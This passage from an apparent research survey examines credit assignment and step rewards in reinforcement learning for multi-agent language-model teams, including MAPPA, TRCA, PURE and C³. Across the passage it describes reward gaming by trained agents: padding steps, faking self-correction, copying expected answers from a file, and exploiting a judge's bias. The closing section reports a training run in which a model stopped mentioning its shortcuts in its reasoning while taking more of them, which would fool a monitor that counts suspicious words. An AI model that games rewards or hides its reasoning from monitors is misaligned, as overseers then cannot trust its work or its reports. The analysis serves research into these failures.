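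Leaving failures out of the policy gradient can also favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose approach A scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while approach B always scores 0.6, which is better on average. In ten runs of each, A has five successes and B has ten, and the successful runs average 0.73. If that average is the baseline, each of A's successes gets an advantage of +0.27 and each of B's gets −0.13, so training favours A. Including A's five failures lowers the baseline to 0.55, and the advantages then sum to −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, so training favours B. The preference updates may not correct the problem, because they penalise the first error in A's failed runs, which may come after the agent has chosen A.

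The boundary between the two kinds of update is also abrupt. A run that scores 0.05 counts as a success, so the method doesn't search it for an error or build a preference pair from it, even if one bad query lowered its score from 1 to 0.05.

A simpler design would keep every run in the policy gradient, with failures scoring zero, and add the preference loss as an extra term. The trainer would still have to choose a weight for that term, and could tune it on held-out tasks.

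## Judge errors and gaming of step rewards

Yang and colleagues' label rule fixes an agent's total credit before the judge labels anything. In many other methods, a judge scores each response on its own merits and the trainer adds up the scores, so the total need not match the result of the run.

### A coach that grades every action

*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) presents MAPPA, a method in which a language model called the coach grades every action from 0 to 10. The coach's input includes the agent's role and input, the action, and any tool output. If the last agent can't find a file that an earlier agent should have saved, the coach is instructed to mark down the earlier agent. The coach gets the correct answer only when it grades the final action, so it grades all the others by how sensible they look.

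The trainer rescales the grades to between 0 and 1 and gives each action the undiscounted sum of its agent's grades from that point on. It then normalises these sums across all agents and tasks in the batch. The tests used a mathematics team (a Problem Solver, a Code Executor and a Verifier) and a data-science team that prepares data, fits a model and submits predictions.

| Task | Model | Untrained team | Best checkpoint |
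|---|---|---|---|
| AMC mathematics | 1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| AIME mathematics | 1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| AMC mathematics | 4B | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| AIME mathematics | 4B | 49.2% | 66.7% |
| Data science | 4B | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The comparison has no team trained on the task score alone, so it doesn't show that the coach's grades work better than an outcome reward. Each figure comes from one training run, at the checkpoint that did best on the test problems. The data-science test has only six tasks.

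Between the 11th and 21st passes through the training tasks, the data-science team's success rate fell from 66.7% to 58.3%, even though the Data Engineer's average grade rose from 5.09 to 5.60. Success fell only on classification tasks and stayed at 87.5% on regression tasks, where the team predicts a number. Li and colleagues found that the coach graded all three agents 0.5 to 1.8 points higher on regression tasks, and they suggest that the agents learned to exploit this bias.

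The agents don't choose their tasks, so they can't directly exploit a scoring bonus for regression. But because MAPPA normalises across tasks, a one-point bonus makes ordinary actions on regression tasks look better than average, and equally good actions on classification tasks look worse. Comparing actions only within a task would remove this effect. Part of the gap between regression and classification scores may also be deserved, since even the untrained team succeeded more often on regression (62.5% against 43.8%).

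The coach can also reward the appearance of careful thought. In one published example, the Problem Solver found the key idea for solving a geometry problem, added a false assumption and noticed the error. It then dropped the whole idea and never reached an answer. The coach gave it 0.8 out of 1 and praised its self-correction. An agent scored this way could earn credit by making mistakes on purpose and then correcting them.

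### Earning more by adding steps

When grades are never negative, an agent can also raise its total by taking more steps. Suppose a Database agent answers a question with one good query, graded 0.9, and in another run writes five middling queries, graded 0.6 each. The single query has a reward-to-go of 0.9, while the five queries have rewards-to-go of 3.0, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. The average of all six is 1.65, so training discourages the single good query (−0.75) and encourages the first middling one (+1.35). It also discourages the last query of the long run (−1.05), because no more grades follow it.

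MAPPA limits the problem by capping the number of turns, at five for the Code Executor. Another approach would be for the trainer to split a fixed amount of credit among the five queries.

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge with fixed rules and rewards some kinds of progress only once. Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark. Five detect newly found information, five detect required operations the agent has carried out, and five detect invalid actions. During training, a program applies these rules to the environment's feedback, so no model grades the runs. This makes the grading consistent, but any flaw in a rule recurs in every run.

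TRCA combines a "foundational" reward, weighted 0.2, with a "breakthrough" reward, weighted 0.8. The foundational reward gives credit each time an action satisfies a positive rule and penalizes invalid actions. The breakthrough reward credits each positive rule only the first time a run satisfies it, so its total has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

An agent can therefore still farm some reward by satisfying the same rule repeatedly. If each category of rules has a total budget of 1, satisfying a rule for the first time earns 0.2 and every repeat earns 0.04. In a 25-step ALFWorld run, 24 repeats would add 0.96 before discounting, almost as much as completing the task. The rules against repeated ineffective actions should catch some of these repeats, but not an action that shows the agent something relevant each time.

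The breakthrough reward is the change in a potential that isn't zero at the end of the run, so an agent can keep the reward for finding the right objects even if it never finishes the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't claim that their rewards preserve the best policy.

| Success rate | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO | TRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 77.9% | 86.7% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 83.3% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
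| WebShop, 1.5B | 71.4% | 65.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| WebShop, 7B | 75.0% | 72.8% | 80.3% | 83.8% |

GraphGPO, the strongest competing method, assigns credit by how steps connect to successful endings. TRCA leads it by about 3 points on WebShop, but its lead on ALFWorld is within the variation between seeds. The rules should help most when successes are rare. Early in training, 96.5% of a small agent's runs failed, and 85.6% of its groups had no successful run to learn from. With 1,920 sampled runs, TRCA reached 34.6% on ALFWorld tasks that involve two objects, compared with 11.5% for GRPO.

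With the breakthrough reward alone, ALFWorld success fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. Removing the foundational reward also removes the only penalty for invalid actions, so the drop doesn't show that rewarding repeats is useful.

### PURE: taking the minimum instead of the sum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute gaming to the summing of step scores itself. When they trained models on mathematics with a process reward model, summing its scores taught the models to describe an approach without solving the problem. The table shows one of their training examples, a wrong solution whose first three steps only discuss the approach.

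| Step | Score | Sum from here on | With PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (approach) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (approach) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (approach) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

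Training on the sum makes discussion of the approach more likely and every solution step less likely, including the two with good scores. The agent can most easily raise its total by stopping before the calculation.

Their method, PURE, judges a solution by its worst step. In the strict form, every step up to the worst one receives the lowest score, and the steps after it receive zero. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for low scores and then sums as usual:

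$$r_i^{*} \;=\; \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature T approaches zero, only the lowest score counts. The last column of the table uses T = 1. All nine steps become less likely, as they would under an outcome reward for a wrong answer, and the probability of the first incorrect step falls the most.

Adding a good step can't raise a strict minimum, but it can raise the weighted version. At temperature T = 1, one more opening step scored 0.97 raises the first step's value from −0.14 to −0.10, and four more make it slightly positive. Adding steps this way increases the reward much more slowly than it does with the sum, where a single extra step adds 0.97. The weighted total also can never exceed the best single score. Lowering the temperature reduces the problem further.

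Training on the sum of step rewards collapsed almost immediately. With PURE, process rewards alone matched training on correct final answers in 30% as many training steps. The best model also used correct-answer rewards for a tenth of the data and averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues still found gaming, including models that wrote a single step or none at all. Using the minimum step reward encourages short answers. If each step independently has a 10% chance of a bad score, the chance that a solution contains at least one rises from 10% with one step to 65% with ten.

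The minimum also suits mathematics better than agent work, because one wrong step usually invalidates a proof, while an agent can often recover from one. Suppose a judge gives the delivery run's plan 0.8, its faulty query −0.6, the corrected query 0.9 and the answer 0.8. Under the strict minimum, the sound plan gets −0.6, the same as the faulty query, and the corrected query gets 0.

Later work suggests that summing step scores is a problem when the scores reward steps that look good whether or not they bring the task closer to success. MAPPA sums its grades and its training didn't collapse, although its coach sees the correct answer when grading the final action and the number of turns is capped. If each step's reward is instead the change in a critic's prediction of success, an agent can't inflate its total with useless steps, because a step that makes success no more likely adds nothing.

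### Reversing misplaced credit

An agent can't increase its reward by adding steps if step rewards are only ever penalties. Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C³*, tested such penalties and found that they can still damage training. Their own method, Confidence-Guided Credit Correction (unrelated to the C3 of Chen and colleagues), leaves the rewards unchanged and adjusts the advantages after the trainer has computed them.

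A set of rules flags a search agent's invalid actions, such as a tool call without its closing tag, and search queries that repeat an earlier one. In a PPO run, 29% of the tokens in flagged turns had positive advantages, so training was making those tokens more likely. Some positive advantages are expected, because PPO centres advantages on zero and many tokens in any run therefore have positive ones. Most tokens in the flagged turns already had negative advantages.

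For each flagged token with a positive advantage A, the method substitutes

$$\tilde A \;=\; -\,\kappa\, q\, A$$

where κ is the average probability that the model gave the tokens of the flagged action, and q is the severity. The severity is 1 for invalid actions and exact repeats, and 0.5 for near repeats. An advantage of +0.4 on an exact repeat written with 90% confidence becomes −0.36. Advantages that are already negative stay as they are. The method therefore never creates positive credit that an agent could collect. It does penalise most heavily the tokens that PPO had rated highest, and if a rule wrongly flags a useful repeat, such as a second try after a search failed, the correction reverses credit that was right.

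| | PPO | PPO with step penalties | PPO with credit correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, seven question sets | 47.8% | 47.1% | 50.2% |
| Questions with repeated queries | 0.159% | 0.474% | 0.064% |

The step penalties were meant to discourage repeated queries, but the agent trained with them made three times as many as the agent trained with plain PPO. According to the paper's appendix, plain PPO subtracted the same kind of penalty at the end of the run, so the two methods differed mainly in where they applied the penalty. Jian and colleagues argue that a penalty on one turn also spreads to other tokens when PPO computes its advantages.

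The drop in repeated queries amounts to about 50 of 51,713 questions, too few to directly explain the gain in accuracy. About two thirds of the gain comes from one question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy rose from 56.4% to 67.9%. The reported standard deviations cover repeated sampling of answers but not repeated training. With GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each kind of reward separately, credit correction raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 49.2%.

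On WebShop, the success rate of the agent with step penalties fell from 69.0% to 11.2%. Its reasoning kept getting longer, and 86% of its responses ran out of space, up from 0.2%. The rate of invalid actions, which the rules target, hardly changed, so monitoring that alone would have missed the problem. The search detector doesn't flag responses that run out of space. If the same was true on WebShop, the agent could avoid penalties by reasoning until it ran out of space, though the experiments don't establish that this caused the drop. Over a similar period, the success rate of the agent with credit correction fell only from 66.2% to 60.8%.

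### Wrong labels under a fixed budget

Yang and colleagues are right that a wrong label under their rule only redistributes an agent's own credit, and in one sense this does stop farming. If an agent adds ten steps that a coach would grade 0.8 each, MAPPA's sum grows by 8, but under the label rule an agent with a total of 0.6 stays at 0.6.

The harm from the remaining errors depends on whether they are random. Suppose the judge flips each label with a probability of 20%. On average, the gap between helpful and harmful responses shrinks to 60% of its true size but keeps the right sign, so the errors average out over enough runs. But the flips add a lot of noise. For an agent with ten responses and λ = 0.5, they give each response's weight a standard deviation of about 0.38, compared with an even share of 0.1.

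Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose the judge is biased toward polished prose, so in every successful run it labels the Database agent's opening restatement and closing summary +1 and its terse, decisive query −1. With a credit of 0.6, the restatement and the summary get 0.4 each and the query gets −0.2. If the trainer uses these credits as advantages, each success makes the query less likely, and failed runs can't offset this because the framework leaves them out of the policy gradient. The error affects only one agent's credit, but it can make that agent stop producing a response the whole team depends on.

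A fixed total doesn't always stop padding either, because padding that the judge labels +1 can still get a positive share.

### When the record can't settle the sign

A more capable judge would make fewer of these errors, but no judge can avoid them all if the log leaves out something that matters. Zhang proves this with an example that fits the delivery team. Suppose the Database agent can query a main server or a backup. It reads a status message showing which of two equally common states the servers are in, but the log doesn't keep the message. The agent uses the main server in the first state and the backup in the second, and every run scores 1. The last two columns of the table show two possibilities for what the runs would have scored with the other server.

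| Server state | Agent's choice | Score | Other server, case A | Other server, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Main | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In case A, the main server always works and the backup works half the time, so choosing the main server raises the average score by 0.5. In case B, choosing the main server lowers the average score by 0.5. The log is identical in both cases, with half the runs using each server and all of them succeeding. No method using only the text, the action and the score can distinguish the two cases, however many runs the judge reads.

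The example is deliberately extreme. A judge may know that backups tend to be out of date and guess correctly, but the guess would rest on that assumption, not on the record. Keeping the status message in the log would help, as would restoring the servers' state and trying the other choice. Zhang treats scores from judges and process reward models as stand-ins for a response's effect until someone has calibrated them against re-runs or a similar test. Of the 42 methods in the survey's full-text audit, 32 address steps whose correctness is hard to verify directly, and only ten address hidden state.

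### Inspecting step rewards

Step rewards give a person more to check than a single score does. A reviewer can sort the steps in a batch by credit, read those at the top and bottom, and judge whether the credit is right. TRCA's rules are especially easy to audit, since anyone can rerun the program and see which rule produced a reward. A program can also check the quotations in FAULT's diagnoses.

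This kind of checking has already found problems. Li and colleagues separated the coach's grades by task type and noticed that regression tasks received higher grades. Jian and colleagues compared advantages with flagged behaviour and found the misplaced credit. With a shared reward, there would have been no step-level grades to analyse.

A MAPPA run on mathematics makes an estimated 3,000 to 10,000 calls to the coach, so people can read only a sample of the grades. The grades can also be misleading, because reward-to-go and normalisation can turn a positive reward into a negative update. An audit should therefore cover the advantages the trainer used as well as the judge's grades. A convincing written explanation isn't evidence that the step had the effect described. Li and colleagues recommend also tracking behaviour that doesn't depend on the coach, such as response length and the rate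 of tool calls.

### Fooling the evaluator

Accurate credit assignment makes a wrong task score more harmful. Suppose the Analyst finds the file with the expected answers and copies the delivery time from it, which raises the team's score from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out credit gives the Analyst 1, and a good critic assigns the whole increase to the response that opened the file. Both methods divide the score correctly, so training reinforces the specific response that cheated. A shared reward would reinforce it too, but with more noise, so the agent would probably learn to cheat more slowly.

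Cheng and colleagues used an answer checker that mistakenly accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions, and training on these solutions collapsed within five updates. Precise credit makes such cheating easier to find, because the cheating response will be near the top when someone reads the highest-scoring steps.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Having a judge penalise reasoning that mentions such cheating can make a model mention it less without making it cheat less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts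 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The effect may vary between models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

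Step-level judges can create the same pressure without anyone intending it. MAPPA's coach comments on an agent's thought process as well as its code, so an agent can raise its grade by changing how it describes its work. TRCA checks its rules against the environment's feedback and applies credit only to action tokens. Credit correction changes the advantages of reasoning tokens in a flagged turn, but its rules depend on the agent's actions, so hiding an intention wouldn't prevent the correction.
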